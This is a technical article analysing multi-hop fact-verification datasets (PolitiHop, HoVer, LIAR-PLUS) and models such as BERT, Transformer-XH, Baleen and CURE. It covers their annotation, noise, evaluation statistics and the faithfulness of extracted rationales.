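One of the claims, from a viral image in early 2020, is that 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam after it was proven that the coronavirus doesn't affect Muslims. The verdict is "false", and the article gives two separate reasons for it.

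One reason concerns a video that supposedly shows the converts. The footage was already on Facebook in May 2019, and in November 2019 it appeared on YouTube with a title about hundreds of conversions in the Philippines. Both posts appeared before the first report of the outbreak, on 31 December 2019, so the video can't show people reacting to the virus. The sentence making this point refers to "both posts", so a reader needs the earlier sentences to know which posts these are.

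The other reason, which the article states directly, is that Muslims are not immune. The article adds that Iran had become the second focal point of the disease, but this helps only a reader who knows that most Iranians are Muslim. HoVer's annotators could not use outside knowledge of this kind.

Neither reason strictly disproves that 20 million people converted. The footage is old, so the video is mislabelled, but people could have converted off camera. An annotator following FEVER's strict guidelines might well have answered "not enough info" if given only the sentences about the video. PolitiHop's annotators judged more as a journalist would and rejected the claim because its supposed proof had been discredited.

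Because an article can give several reasons, a claim can have several evidence sets, each sufficient on its own. Ostrowski and colleagues mark two in the coronavirus article. The 300 claims for training average 2.44 sets each, with 2.59 sentences per set. Ostrowski and colleagues turned every set into a separate example, then used 592 of the resulting 733 examples for training and 141 as a development set.

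Two annotators worked on each of the 200 test claims, and the test set combines their choices, with an average of 4.08 evidence sets per claim. Each claim's sets together contain an average of almost 12 different sentences, out of about 28 in the article, so more than two fifths of a typical test article counts as evidence.

### The missing label and the disagreements

PolitiHop, like HoVer, started with a label for claims that the evidence does not settle. Annotators seldom used this label, "not enough evidence", and often disagreed when they did. Ostrowski and colleagues dropped it and relabelled the claims that had it as true, half-true or false. A third annotator decided when the first two disagreed on the verdict.

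The label was probably rare because PolitiFact publishes an article only when it has reached a rating, so the evidence nearly always supports a verdict. A system in use would also be given claims for which nobody has found good evidence, and PolitiHop can't show whether it would recognise them.

Most PolitiHop claims are false, whereas LIAR's ratings are balanced:

| Part | False | Half-true | True | Total |
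|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and development | 216 | 47 | 37 | 300 |
| Test | 149 | 30 | 21 | 200 |

Agreement on the verdicts was 0.638 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does. Kappa was almost the same, at 0.637. These figures look low partly because two people who mostly answer "false" will often agree by chance. If both annotators used the labels in the proportions of the test set, chance agreement would be about 0.59:

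0.745² + 0.15² + 0.105² ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 0.637 then means that they gave the same verdict for about 85% of the claims:

0.59 + 0.637 × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.85

Annotators' agreement on which sentences count as evidence was only 0.437, and it was lower for longer articles. Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. For the coronavirus claim, one could choose the sentences about the video and another the sentences about Iran, and both would have good evidence. A system can therefore lose points for choosing a sentence that a third annotator might have accepted.

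### How BERT and Transformer-XH combine sentences

Ostrowski and colleagues compared two models that differ only in that one can pass information between sentences. Both first run BERT on each sentence of the article separately, together with the claim and the speaker's name. BERT represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list through attention, which mixes in a weighted combination of the other tokens' lists. An extra token at the start of the text serves as a summary of the sentence and the claim.

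In the plain BERT model, one output layer turns this summary into a probability for each verdict. Another gives the sentence a weight for its importance. The final probability of a verdict is a weighted sum over all the sentences:

P(verdict) = Σ weight of sentence × P(verdict given that sentence alone)

The six sentences with the highest weights are the evidence that the model returns.

This resembles the majority vote that Columbia's team used in the FEVER competition, except that some sentences count for more than others. It has the same weakness. Suppose the model assigns "false" a probability of 0.5 from the sentence about the May 2019 Facebook post alone, and 0.6 from the sentence about the date of the outbreak alone. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average lies between 0.5 and 0.6, but a person who saw both sentences would be much more confident that the claim is false.

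Transformer-XH lets the sentences affect each other before the model judges them. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer-XH*, added a second kind of attention, which connects the summary token of each sentence to the summary tokens of other sentences. For sentence *i*, the model computes a mixture of information from the sentences *j* that connect to it:

mixtureᵢ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) × vⱼ

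The model calculates three lists of numbers, q, k and v, from each summary token, and d is the length of q and k. The product of qᵢ and kⱼ measures how relevant sentence *j* is to sentence *i*. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and vⱼ is the information that sentence *j* contributes.

The model then combines the mixture with sentence *i*'s own summary. In the coronavirus article, the summary of the sentence about the Facebook post could now include the date of the outbreak, and the model could give "false" a high probability from that summary alone. Each further layer lets information travel one more step, so with three layers it can pass from one sentence to another through two others. For PolitiHop, Ostrowski and colleagues used three layers and connected every sentence to every other.

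Results from Zhao and colleagues gave good reason to expect this to help. On HotpotQA questions that require a reader to go from one article to another, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 31.3% when it processed each document alone. Transformer-XH reached 50.3% with one hop, 52.4% with three and 50.1% with six. On FEVER claims with several evidence sentences, Transformer-XH had a joint score of 58.5%, compared with 39.2% for KGAT, an earlier system that also connects sentences in a graph. The two systems scored about the same on the whole FEVER test set, where most claims need one sentence.

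### Results on full articles

In the main experiment, Ostrowski and colleagues gave each model the whole article except the summary. The table shows test results in percent. The joint score is the FEVER version, which requires only one complete evidence set.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always "false" | 75.0 | 28.6 | none | none |
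| PolitiHop | BERT | 76.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 24.5 |
| PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 75.5 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| LIAR-PLUS | BERT | 76.0 | 57.0 | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Transformer-XH | 79.5 | 56.3 | 30.3 | 12.0 |
| LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | BERT | 79.5 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 23.5 |
| LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 80.5 | 57.3 | 47.2 | 24.5 |
| FEVER, LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 83.0 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 21.5 |
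| None | Human annotator | not reported | 76.3 | 52.4 | not reported |

With training on LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, Transformer-XH gave the right verdict for 161 of the 200 claims. For only 49 of these did it also return a complete evidence set. A program that chooses sentences and verdicts at random has a joint score of 4.5%. (The main results table gives 0.7%, but it seems to have swapped this program's test and development scores, which appear the other way round in a second table.)

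The evidence F1 of 47.2, which seems close to the annotator's 52.4, depends heavily on how many sentences the model returns. It returns six, which can cover at most about half of the 12 or so that count as evidence in a typical test article, so even a perfect choice would have an F1 of only about 68. When Ostrowski and colleagues had the model return ten sentences with the same ranking, its F1 rose to 51.0.

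The model's precision, 54.5%, was higher than the annotator's 49.2%, probably because the model got credit for sentences that either annotator chose, while an annotator can only be compared fairly with the other one. On the verdicts, where this problem doesn't arise, the annotator's macro-F1 was 19 points higher than the model's.

Ostrowski and colleagues also trained Transformer-XH to predict verdicts without training it to find evidence. Its joint score dropped from 24.5% to 13.0%, but its accuracy was 81.5%, slightly higher than when it was trained on both tasks. So a model can learn to predict these verdicts about equally well without learning to rank the annotators' sentences highly.

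Sentence position also seemed to matter. Neither model normally receives this information, but when Ostrowski and colleagues added it during training on PolitiHop, the accuracy of Transformer-XH rose to 84.0% and its joint score to 26.5%, the highest on full articles. BERT didn't improve. Position may help a model follow the argument, but the model may also use it to learn where journalists usually put their strongest evidence.

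### Did the extra hops help?

When trained on the same data, BERT and Transformer-XH differed by at most 3.5 points in accuracy and one point in joint score. Ostrowski and colleagues call this surprising because Transformer-XH had done so well on FEVER and HotpotQA.

Another experiment varied the number of hop layers from one to seven, using shortened articles with fewer noise sentences. Test accuracy ranged from 76.5% to 82.0% with no clear pattern. Four layers gave the highest macro-F1 on the test set and the lowest on the development set, while five layers did the reverse. The joint score was 33.0% with one, four or seven layers.

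In a test on the 141 development examples, with noise sentences that share a name with the evidence, Transformer-XH had a larger lead over BERT on claims that need fewer evidence sentences. Its joint score was 74.4% on evidence sets of one or two sentences, compared with 62.2% for BERT. On sets of three or more, the scores were 42.4% and 40.7%, a difference of one example. If passing information between sentences were what helped, the lead should have been larger on the longer sets.

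The attention weights shifted slightly toward the evidence sentences. In the last hop layer, these sentences received about 8% more weight than average as sources of information, and the other sentences received 3 to 4% less. The difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is so small that the model still mixed in a great deal of information from irrelevant sentences.

Ostrowski and colleagues conclude that Transformer-XH does better when it returns more than two sentences and uses more than one hop, and that this supports the view that the task is multi-hop. The annotations support that view, since three quarters of the claims need more than one sentence, but the model's results add little. Returning more sentences would help almost any model on the test set, because so many sentences there count as evidence, and the experiment with one to seven layers showed no clear benefit from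 extra hops.

### Training on LIAR-PLUS and FEVER first

A few hundred examples are very little for training a neural network, so Ostrowski and colleagues tried training on larger datasets first. Starting with LIAR-PLUS improved the verdicts, raising macro-F1 from 43.3 to 57.3 for Transformer-XH and from 44.8 to 57.8 for BERT. Macro-F1 rose much more than accuracy, which gained five points at most, because the models got better at the two rare labels.

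It helped much less with the evidence. Transformer-XH's joint score rose by one point and BERT's fell by one. Training on LIAR-PLUS alone gave joint scores of only 12 to 13%, so the models needed PolitiHop's annotations to learn which sentences to return.

Some of the gain on verdicts may come from overlap between the datasets rather than from transfer. Ostrowski and colleagues number the PolitiHop articles by the claim's number in LIAR, so some claims may be in both PolitiHop and LIAR-PLUS. If any test claims are in the LIAR-PLUS training set, a model could already have seen their articles and ratings. The coronavirus claim, at least, is too recent to be in LIAR-PLUS.

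FEVER is more than ten times as large as LIAR-PLUS, but adding it as a first training step gave mixed results. On the test set, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.0%, while the joint score fell from 24.5% to 21.5%. On the development set, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.2% and the joint score from 38.3% to 32.6%. Ostrowski and colleagues concluded that the added step did not help.

They suggest that FEVER's language is too different from PolitiHop's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions, was 0.278 between FEVER and PolitiHop but only 0.063 between LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. FEVER also has the label "not enough info" where PolitiHop has "half-true", and its claims come with far fewer sentences to choose from. The experiment can't show which of these differences is responsible.

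### How much 200 claims can show

The test set is small enough that chance could explain many of these differences. The standard error of a percentage shows how much it would typically vary if the researchers had drawn a different sample of claims. For an accuracy of 80.5% on 200 claims, it is

√(0.805 × 0.195 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. For a joint score of 24.5% it is 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the accuracy of the main Transformer-XH model could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 86%. Always answering "false" scores 75%. The macro-F1 is better evidence that the model learned something, because it is twice that of the program that always answers "false".

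Two models that take the same test share its easy and hard claims, so a comparison between them can be more precise than these intervals suggest. But even the most favourable assumption doesn't establish the gain in accuracy from FEVER, which amounts to five claims. Suppose the model with FEVER training was right on every claim that the other model got right, and on five more. If the two models were equally good, all five would favour the same model with a probability of

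2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In practice, each model was probably right on some claims that the other got wrong, which would make the evidence even weaker. Transformer-XH has a smaller lead over BERT with the same training, at two claims in accuracy and two in joint score.

The standard error also leaves out differences between training runs. A neural network's results depend somewhat on the random numbers it starts from, and Ostrowski and colleagues trained each model only once. The test with one to seven hop layers gives an idea of how unstable the scores are. Macro-F1 fell from 65.0 with four layers to 55.3 with five, although there is no obvious reason why a fifth layer should hurt so much. The test set has only 21 true and 30 half-true claims, so a few changed verdicts can move macro-F1 by several points.

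A few differences are large enough to trust more. After training on PolitiHop, with or without LIAR-PLUS, the models returned a complete evidence set and the right verdict for 47 to 49 claims, compared with 24 to 26 after training on LIAR-PLUS alone. The gap is about three standard errors and appears for both BERT and Transformer-XH. The 13-point gain in macro-F1 from LIAR-PLUS also appears for both models, but it depends on the 51 claims with rare labels.

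## How are the three datasets put into one format, and what differences remain?

Researchers need claims that come with both relevant and irrelevant evidence to find out which sentences a model's verdict depends on. *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) puts HoVer, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop into one format for this purpose. *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, keeps that format.

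Each example has a claim, a fixed number of evidence sentences and a verdict. Each evidence sentence is labeled as a rationale or as noise. Si and colleagues define noise as evidence that closely resembles the claim in meaning and wording but is irrelevant to checking it.

One HoVer claim in this format is that an unnamed organism and Panax are both plant genera, and that the gulf named after the organism is part of the Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System. Its verdict is "supported". The five sentences, slightly shortened, are:

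| Wikipedia article | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System | The wetlands are on the south-west coast of the Gulf of Carpentaria. | rationale |
| Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System | The land runs along the coast opposite the Sir Edward Pellew Group of Islands. | noise |
| Panax | The Panax genus belongs to the ivy family. | rationale |
| Carpentaria | The carpentaria palm is the only species in the genus Carpentaria. | rationale |
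| Sir Edward Pellew Group of Islands | The islands are in the south-west corner of the Gulf of Carpentaria. | noise |

Together, the two noise sentences place the wetlands on the Gulf of Carpentaria, as the first rationale does. A model that used them instead would be reasoning soundly, but according to the labels it would be relying on noise. So "noise" means only that the dataset does not list a sentence as needed.

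The rationales also leave a gap, because none of them explains where the gulf got its name. (It got it from Pieter de Carpentier, a Dutch colonial governor, and the palm got its name from the gulf. The claim has this backwards, although its label is "supported".)

### How much of the evidence is noise

The share of noise follows from the average number of rationales per claim:

noise share = 1 − average rationales / sentences per claim

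The table gives the figures that Si and colleagues report, with the noise shares calculated from them.

| | HoVer | LIAR-PLUS | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per claim | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Average rationales, development set | 3.37 | 3.93 | 2.55 |
| Noise share, development set | 33% | 61% | 49% |
| Training examples | 18,171 | 6,341 | 592 |
| Development examples | 4,000 | 771 | 141 |
| Number of possible verdicts | 2 | 3 | 3 |

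About two thirds of the sentences in HoVer are rationales, but only two fifths are in LIAR-PLUS. Because of this difference, telling rationales from noise would be a different task in each dataset even if the noise were similar.

In HoVer, the amount of noise also falls as the number of hops rises. A four-hop claim needs at least four rationales, one from each document, which leaves room for at most one noise sentence if the evidence is complete. A two-hop claim can have three noise sentences.

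Si and colleagues also renamed HoVer's "not supported" verdict to "refutes". Jiang and colleagues had created that verdict by merging "refuted" and "not enough info", so a true claim that the evidence doesn't settle is now labeled false.

### How Baleen collects evidence for HoVer

For HoVer, Si and colleagues followed Khattab and colleagues and used sentences that a search had retrieved. The noise thus consists of a search system's mistakes. That system, Baleen, searches Wikipedia in rounds and condenses what it finds after each round into a few sentences:

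1. A retriever compares the query with passages from Wikipedia and returns the best 25. In the first round, the query is the claim itself.
2. A language model reads each passage together with the query and scores every sentence in it.
3. Another model reads the highest-scoring sentences side by side and keeps those to which it gives a positive score.
4. Baleen adds these sentences to the claim, and the longer text becomes the query for the next round.

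Baleen always runs four rounds on HoVer, because its input does not include the number of hops in a claim. For the claim about the umpire Red Flaherty, the first three rounds add, in order, the sentences about the World Series he umpired, the 1965 series and Sandy Koufax.

Condensing keeps the query short by replacing 25 passages with a few sentences. But after the first round, the Flaherty query still contains many details irrelevant to the article Baleen needs next, such as the years 1955, 1958 and 1970 and the Hall of Fame. A retriever that tried to match the whole query would probably return the wrong passages.

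Baleen's retriever therefore counts only the parts of the query that match a passage best. Like BERT, it represents each token as a list of numbers. For query token *i*, it finds the most similar token *j* in the passage:

Mᵢ = maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

ColBERT, the earlier retriever on which Baleen's builds, adds up Mᵢ over all the query's tokens. Baleen's retriever adds up only the largest values, once for the claim and once for the sentences collected so far, and the passage's score is the sum of the two. The article on the 1965 World Series can then score highly by matching "MVP" and "1965", however badly it matches the other years.

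Training such a system is also difficult because HoVer lists the documents a claim needs but not the order in which to find them. Khattab and colleagues use the retriever's own rankings to set the order. The needed documents that it ranks highly from the claim alone become the targets for the first round. They then add the rationales from those documents to the query, train a new retriever on the remaining documents, and repeat the process for each round. Finally, they train a single retriever on the targets from all the rounds.

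Baleen's 100 retrieved passages included every needed document for 92.2% of supported claims in the development set, compared with 44.6% for TF-IDF. For four-hop claims, the figures were 85.1% and 15.6%. Both of Baleen's new techniques helped most on these claims. Baleen's four-hop figure fell to 73.4% with ColBERT as the retriever, and to 65.6% with a simple rule for ordering documents, based on whether one document's title appears in another.

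Finding the right sentences remained harder than finding the right documents. The sentences Baleen finally selected exactly matched the annotators' rationales for 39.2% of all development claims and 33.3% of four-hop claims. Its evidence F1 was 81.5, so most mismatches probably involved only a sentence or two.

These near misses are plausible noise. One HoVer claim states that Nicole Provis's partner at a 1992 tennis tournament won more championship doubles titles than Vasek Pospisil. The rationales identify the partner as Elizabeth Smylie and give the doubles titles that she and Pospisil each won. The noise sentence gives the number of singles titles won by Jack Sock, who won Pospisil's doubles titles with him. To filter it out, a model has to distinguish Sock from Smylie and Pospisil, and singles titles from doubles titles.

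### The rationales that Baleen missed

If Baleen missed a rationale for a supported claim, the five sentences would no longer justify the verdict. A careful reader would then answer "not supported" and be marked wrong, and a model trained on such examples would learn to guess. Si and colleagues do not say whether they put the missing rationales back. They must have adjusted Baleen's output in some way, because Baleen keeps a varying number of sentences and the common format always has five.

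The averages offer a clue. HoVer requires at least one rationale per document, and the sizes of the dataset's parts give the average number of documents per claim:

| | Documents per claim | Rationales per claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.67 | 3.04 | 0.37 |
| Development | 2.98 | 3.37 | 0.39 |

Baleen misses more on long claims, which make up a larger share of the development set than of the training set. If the missing rationales had not been restored, the difference should be smaller in the development set, but it is slightly larger. This suggests that Si and colleagues restored the missing sentences or that very few were missing, though the reason could also be that long claims had more rationales per document to begin with.

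The three HoVer examples that Si and colleagues print all include a rationale from every document that seems necessary to verify the claim. But when they had annotators mark the important words in 150 HoVer claims, they told the annotators that the evidence sometimes lacks enough information and that they should skip such claims. Some evidence sets may therefore still be incomplete, because of either the search or gaps in HoVer's own rationales.

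If Si and colleagues restored the missing sentences, the format no longer tests search at all. Even if they did not, a model only chooses among five sentences, most of them relevant. Either way, it no longer has to find articles that the claim does not name, which is HoVer's main difficulty.

### PolitiHop's three kinds of evidence set

In PolitiHop, the sentences around the rationales come from a journalist's article about the same claim. Ostrowski and colleagues prepared the data in three ways, which differ in what a model has to ignore:

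- **Full article:** the model receives every sentence except those in the closing summary.
- **Even split:** the model receives the rationales and at most an equal number of other sentences from the article.
- **Adversarial:** each of those other sentences gives way to a random sentence from any PolitiFact article that shares at least one name with the rationales.

Evidence and non-evidence sentences are evenly split only in the test set, where all of a claim's evidence sets count together. In the training and development data, each evidence set is a separate example, and Ostrowski and colleagues report two to three times as many non-evidence sentences as evidence sentences. This is probably because they matched the number of non-evidence sentences to all the evidence in the article, which averages 6.33 sentences, while a single set averages only 2.59.

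Because each set becomes a separate example, good evidence can count as noise. The sentence about Muslims not being immune, for instance, is good evidence against the claim, but it counts as noise in the example built from the coronavirus article's sentences about the video.

The number of evidence sets counted has a large effect on scores. When the same Transformer-XH model chose six sentences per example, its precision was 54.5% on the test set, where every evidence set counts, and 23.8% on the development set, where only one does. Development examples have about 2.5 rationales each, so even a perfect choice of six sentences would have a precision of only about 43%.

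The common format gives each PolitiHop claim five sentences, with slightly more rationales than noise. Si and colleagues do not specify which of PolitiHop's three versions they started from or how they chose the noise. The noise was probably other sentences from the same article, since they mention only a limit on the number of sentences. Some of these could belong to the claim's other evidence sets.

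### What the adversarial test showed

Ostrowski and colleagues built the adversarial version to see whether a model selects sentences just because they mention the right names. The table shows Transformer-XH's test results in percent after training on LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Evidence precision | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | Full article | 80.5 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 24.5 |
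| Even split | Even split | 82.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 31.0 |
| Full article | Adversarial | 77.0 | 55.8 | 75.6 | 33.0 |
| Even split | Adversarial | 77.0 | 56.4 | 76.0 | 33.5 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 79.0 | 57.1 | 83.4 | 38.5 |

The adversarial sentences were easier to reject than ordinary ones. Evidence precision for the model trained on the even split rose from 66.7% to 76.0% on the adversarial test. Random choice would give about 50% on either test. A sentence from another article may share a politician's name with the evidence but is usually about something else, whereas one from the same article shares the names, the topic and often the argument.

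Verdict accuracy fell from 82.0% to 77.0%, a difference of ten claims out of 200. The adversarial version removes the rest of the article, so the model may have been using sentences that the annotators had not marked. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on the development set fell by only one example, from 71.6% to 70.9%.

Ostrowski and colleagues also divided the adversarial development examples by how much the names in the rationales overlap with those in the other sentences. They measured overlap as the number of names the two groups share, divided by the number of distinct names across both. Transformer-XH had a joint score of 62.3% when the overlap was below 40% and 60.9% when it was higher, while BERT's score fell from 59.0% to 49.3%.

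They concluded that Transformer-XH is more robust to shared names. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 61 and 69 examples, so the standard error of BERT's drop is almost nine points, about as large as the drop. The names also affected Transformer-XH, since its evidence F1 fell from 59.1 to 48.5.

### Did people mark all the rationales?

Si and colleagues state that people annotated the sentence rationales in all three datasets. This is true of HoVer, whose rationales come from crowdworkers, and of PolitiHop, whose annotators read whole articles, but it is almost certainly wrong for LIAR-PLUS.

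Alhindi and colleagues describe the evidence in LIAR-PLUS as automatically extracted, and on a poster about the dataset they call their method "slightly noisy". The method copies an article's closing sentences and does not label the other sentences. The released dataset does not include the full articles. Ostrowski and colleagues list the lack of annotated evidence sentences as a shortcoming of LIAR-PLUS.

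Yet Si and colleagues used a version of LIAR-PLUS from Ostrowski and colleagues in which every claim has one set of labelled evidence sentences. The labels probably come from the method of Atanasova and colleagues, who worked in the same University of Copenhagen research group as the PolitiHop team and shared two members with it. Their program picked out the sentences in each article that best matched the journalist's justification.

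The program measures the match with ROUGE-2, an F1 score for pairs of neighbouring words. It picks up to four sentences, one at a time, to raise this score. The LIAR-PLUS examples in the common format average 3.89 rationales in training and 3.93 in development.

One claim in LIAR-PLUS is that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. According to the justification, far smaller spills have been devastating. A sentence in the article makes the same point and shares five word pairs with the justification, including "far smaller" and "been devastating", so ROUGE-2 works well here.

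The justification also notes that two of the world's largest blowouts took place in the United States in 1970. The article supports this with a sentence that ranks two American spills from that year eighth and tenth. A person would probably mark this sentence as evidence because it directly contradicts the claim, but the program is unlikely to choose it because it shares almost no word pairs with the justification.

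Atanasova and colleagues found that choosing sentences loses information. DistilBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.300 on the six ratings when given only the chosen sentences and 0.313 when given the article without its summary.

Si and colleagues print a LIAR-PLUS example that makes human annotation even less likely. In it, a Texas official claims that he was the only statewide elected official to speak in favor of a guest worker plan at the state's 2012 Republican convention. Two of the example's ten sentences are labeled "rationale". One is about the official's remark that he was unique in this. The other begins "Click here for more" and directs readers to a page about PolitiFact's ratings.

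No reader would mark that line as evidence, but a program could easily choose it. If the article ended with the same line and the extraction program copied it into the justification, the two would match exactly. If a program chose the evidence, that would also explain why the example has two rationales instead of four, since a program that stops when adding sentences no longer raises the score will sometimes stop early.

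Because the "Click here" line is labeled as a rationale, a model scores higher if it relies on the line than if it ignores it. Agreement with the LIAR-PLUS rationale labels therefore measures how well a model picks out sentences that resemble the journalist's summary, which are often but not always good evidence.

### Why only 6,341 training claims remain

LIAR-PLUS has more than 10,000 training claims and six ratings, while the common-format version has 6,341 training claims and three verdicts. Merging ratings would not reduce the number of claims, so the common-format version must leave out some ratings entirely.

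The results from Si and colleagues make it possible to work out which ones. Two of the systems they compared gave the same verdict to every LIAR-PLUS claim, as their macro-F1 scores show. Their accuracies were 47.73% and 30.61%, which correspond to 368 and 236 of the 771 development claims. That leaves 167 for the remaining verdict. These counts closely match four of the six ratings in LIAR's validation set:

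| Verdict in the common format | Ratings it probably includes | Claims in LIAR's validation set | Claims in the common format |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False, Pants on Fire | 379 | 368 |
| Half-true | Half True | 248 | 236 |
| True | True | 169 | 167 |
| Total | | 796 | 771 |

The missing ratings would then be Mostly True and Mostly False. The same selection from LIAR's training set gives 6,624 claims, 283 more than the common format has. The articles for those 283 claims could have been unavailable or too short, since Atanasova and colleagues had also removed articles with fewer than three sentences outside the summary.

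Leaving out Mostly True and Mostly False makes the task much easier, because they are the ratings next to Half True and even people struggle to tell adjacent ratings apart. Every remaining claim is clearly true, clearly false or in the middle. Si and colleagues' verdict model was right on 83.14% of these claims, but this figure can't be compared with results on all six ratings.

### Can one claim be in both training and development data?

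PolitiHop's 733 training and development examples come from only 300 claims. If Ostrowski and colleagues split the examples at random, evidence sets for the same claim could appear in both the training and development sets. A model trained on that claim could then reproduce its memorized verdict on the development example.

This would affect most of the development set. If a claim has three evidence sets and one is in the development set, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data.

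Ostrowski and colleagues do not say how they divided the data, but they seem to have kept all examples of the same claim in the same set. The usual 80/20 division of 733 examples would put 147 in the development set, not 141. If they instead set aside 60 of the 300 claims, the number of examples would depend on how many evidence sets those claims had, and 141 would be unsurprising. Checking the claim numbers in the released files would show whether any claim appears in more than one set.

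It matters more for the common format than for the original results, because Ostrowski and colleagues also tested their models on 200 separate claims. The PolitiHop accuracies from Si and colleagues evidently come from the development set, since they all correspond to whole numbers of its 141 claims (71.63% is 101, for example).

### What still differs

The three datasets share a format, but a hop means something different in each. The HoVer claim about the wetlands needs facts from three articles. In a PolitiHop example from Si and colleagues, the claim is that an MSNBC reporter was fired for using a racial slur. One rationale is that she was not fired, and the other is that her mistake was an accident, not a slur. Either is enough to reject the claim, so a model could give the right verdict without combining them. LIAR-PLUS has no annotations showing how its labelled sentences connect.

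| | HoVer | LIAR-PLUS | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of claims | Crowdworkers wrote them from questions and answers about Wikipedia | Public statements that PolitiFact checked | Public statements that PolitiFact checked |
| Source of evidence | Several Wikipedia articles | One PolitiFact article, without its summary | One PolitiFact article, without its summary |
| Verdicts | Supported; not supported (renamed "refutes") | False, half-true, true; probably no claims rated Mostly True or Mostly False | False, half-true, true |
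| Meaning of a hop | Another document | Not defined | Another linked sentence in the same article |
| Who marked the rationales | Crowdworkers | Probably a program that compared sentences with the summary | Trained readers of the whole article |
| Kind of noise | Sentences that a search system wrongly returned | Other sentences from the same article | Probably other sentences from the same article, possibly including valid evidence |
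| Search in the original dataset | Yes, across Wikipedia | No | Only within one article |
| Search in the common format | No, only a choice among 5 sentences | No, only a choice among 10 sentences | No, only a choice among 5 sentences |

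## How can one tell whether a verdict rests on the right sentences?

A joint score shows that a system gave the right verdict and returned the right evidence, but not that the evidence led to the verdict. A model could return both sentences about Patrick Carpentier and the Ford Fusion and still answer "supported" only because of how the claim is worded.

Researchers therefore separate two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider good evidence, such as the sentences that annotators marked. Faithfulness is how well it shows what the model's verdict depended on. People can judge plausibility by reading, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) points out that ERASER, a widely used benchmark for explanations, uses human ratings only for plausibility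 and measures faithfulness by running the model again with part of the input removed.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming good to a reader, or the reverse. For example, if a model relied on an irrelevant sentence, a faithful explanation has to include it, and a reader would find that explanation poor.

### Erasure search

Erasure search looks for the largest part of the input that can be removed without changing the model's verdict, and the rest is the explanation. Si and colleagues prefer this to explanations based on attention weights because words with low weights can still affect the verdict unless they are removed.

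The claim about Panax and the Port McArthur wetlands comes with three rationales and two noise sentences. If the verdict is still "supported" after the noise sentences are removed, the three rationales were enough for the model. But the model may still have used the noise sentences in its original verdict. Together they give the same location as one of the rationales, so the verdict could stay the same if either that rationale or the noise sentences were removed. Erasure search finds one sufficient set of sentences when there may be several.

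The claim also stays in the input, because Si and colleagues remove words only from the evidence. If a model's verdict depends on the claim's wording alone, any set of sentences will pass the test. If a model answers "false" to everything, even an empty set passes. A useful second check is therefore to remove the selected sentences and see whether the verdict changes.

### How CURE chooses words and sentences

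Si and colleagues developed the erasure method CURE, short for "consistent multi-granular rationale extraction", and tested it on the three datasets. They argue that whole sentences are too coarse as explanations. The rationale about the wetlands, for example, also gives their size, which is irrelevant to the claim. But methods that choose single words often choose them from noise sentences. VMASK, an earlier method, kept words from all five sentences in the Panax example.

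CURE chooses words and sentences at the same time:

1. Si and colleagues train a model to give verdicts. It uses RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, to read each sentence together with the claim. Three layers pass information between the sentences, much as in Transformer-XH.
2. They freeze this model, so that later training cannot change the thing they want to explain.
3. A small network reads the frozen model's internal representation of each word and gives the word a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove). These values form the word mask.
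4. A second network does the same for each sentence, which gives the sentence mask.
5. CURE combines the masks by intersection, so a word stays only if both the word and its sentence have a 1.
6. The frozen model gives a new verdict from the claim and the remaining words.

The two small networks learn by minimising a weighted sum of five losses:

L = λ₁ L(fidelity) + λ₂ L(consistency) + λ₃ L(sentence salience) + λ₄ L(word salience) + λ₅ L(size)

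Fidelity compares the frozen model's scores for the possible verdicts before and after the removal. If f(G) is the list of scores for the full input and f(G′) the list for the reduced input, the loss is the distance between them:

L(fidelity) = ‖f(G) − f(G′)‖

The consistency loss measures how far the word mask and the sentence mask disagree. CURE adds up the importance of the words in each sentence and converts these totals into shares. It also converts the importance scores of the sentences into shares. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. Minimising it makes CURE less likely to give high importance to the words in a sentence that has low importance in the sentence mask.

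Salience has two parts. The sentence part penalises CURE for choosing sentences other than the dataset's labelled rationales. The word part uses integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how strongly each word influences the model's output, and penalises CURE for departing from those estimates. The size loss grows with the number of words kept.

The sentence part of salience mixes plausibility into a method meant to measure faithfulness, because it rewards CURE for choosing the labelled sentences whether or not the frozen model uses them. The fidelity loss corrects this only when leaving out a sentence changes the model's scores. In the Panax example, a model could rely on the two noise sentences, and CURE could still leave them out without a penalty because a rationale contains the same information.

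### How much the verdicts change

The frozen model lost little accuracy when it received only the words that CURE kept. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.0% on HoVer, from 83.1% to 82.1% on LIAR-PLUS, and from 71.6% to 69.5% on PolitiHop.

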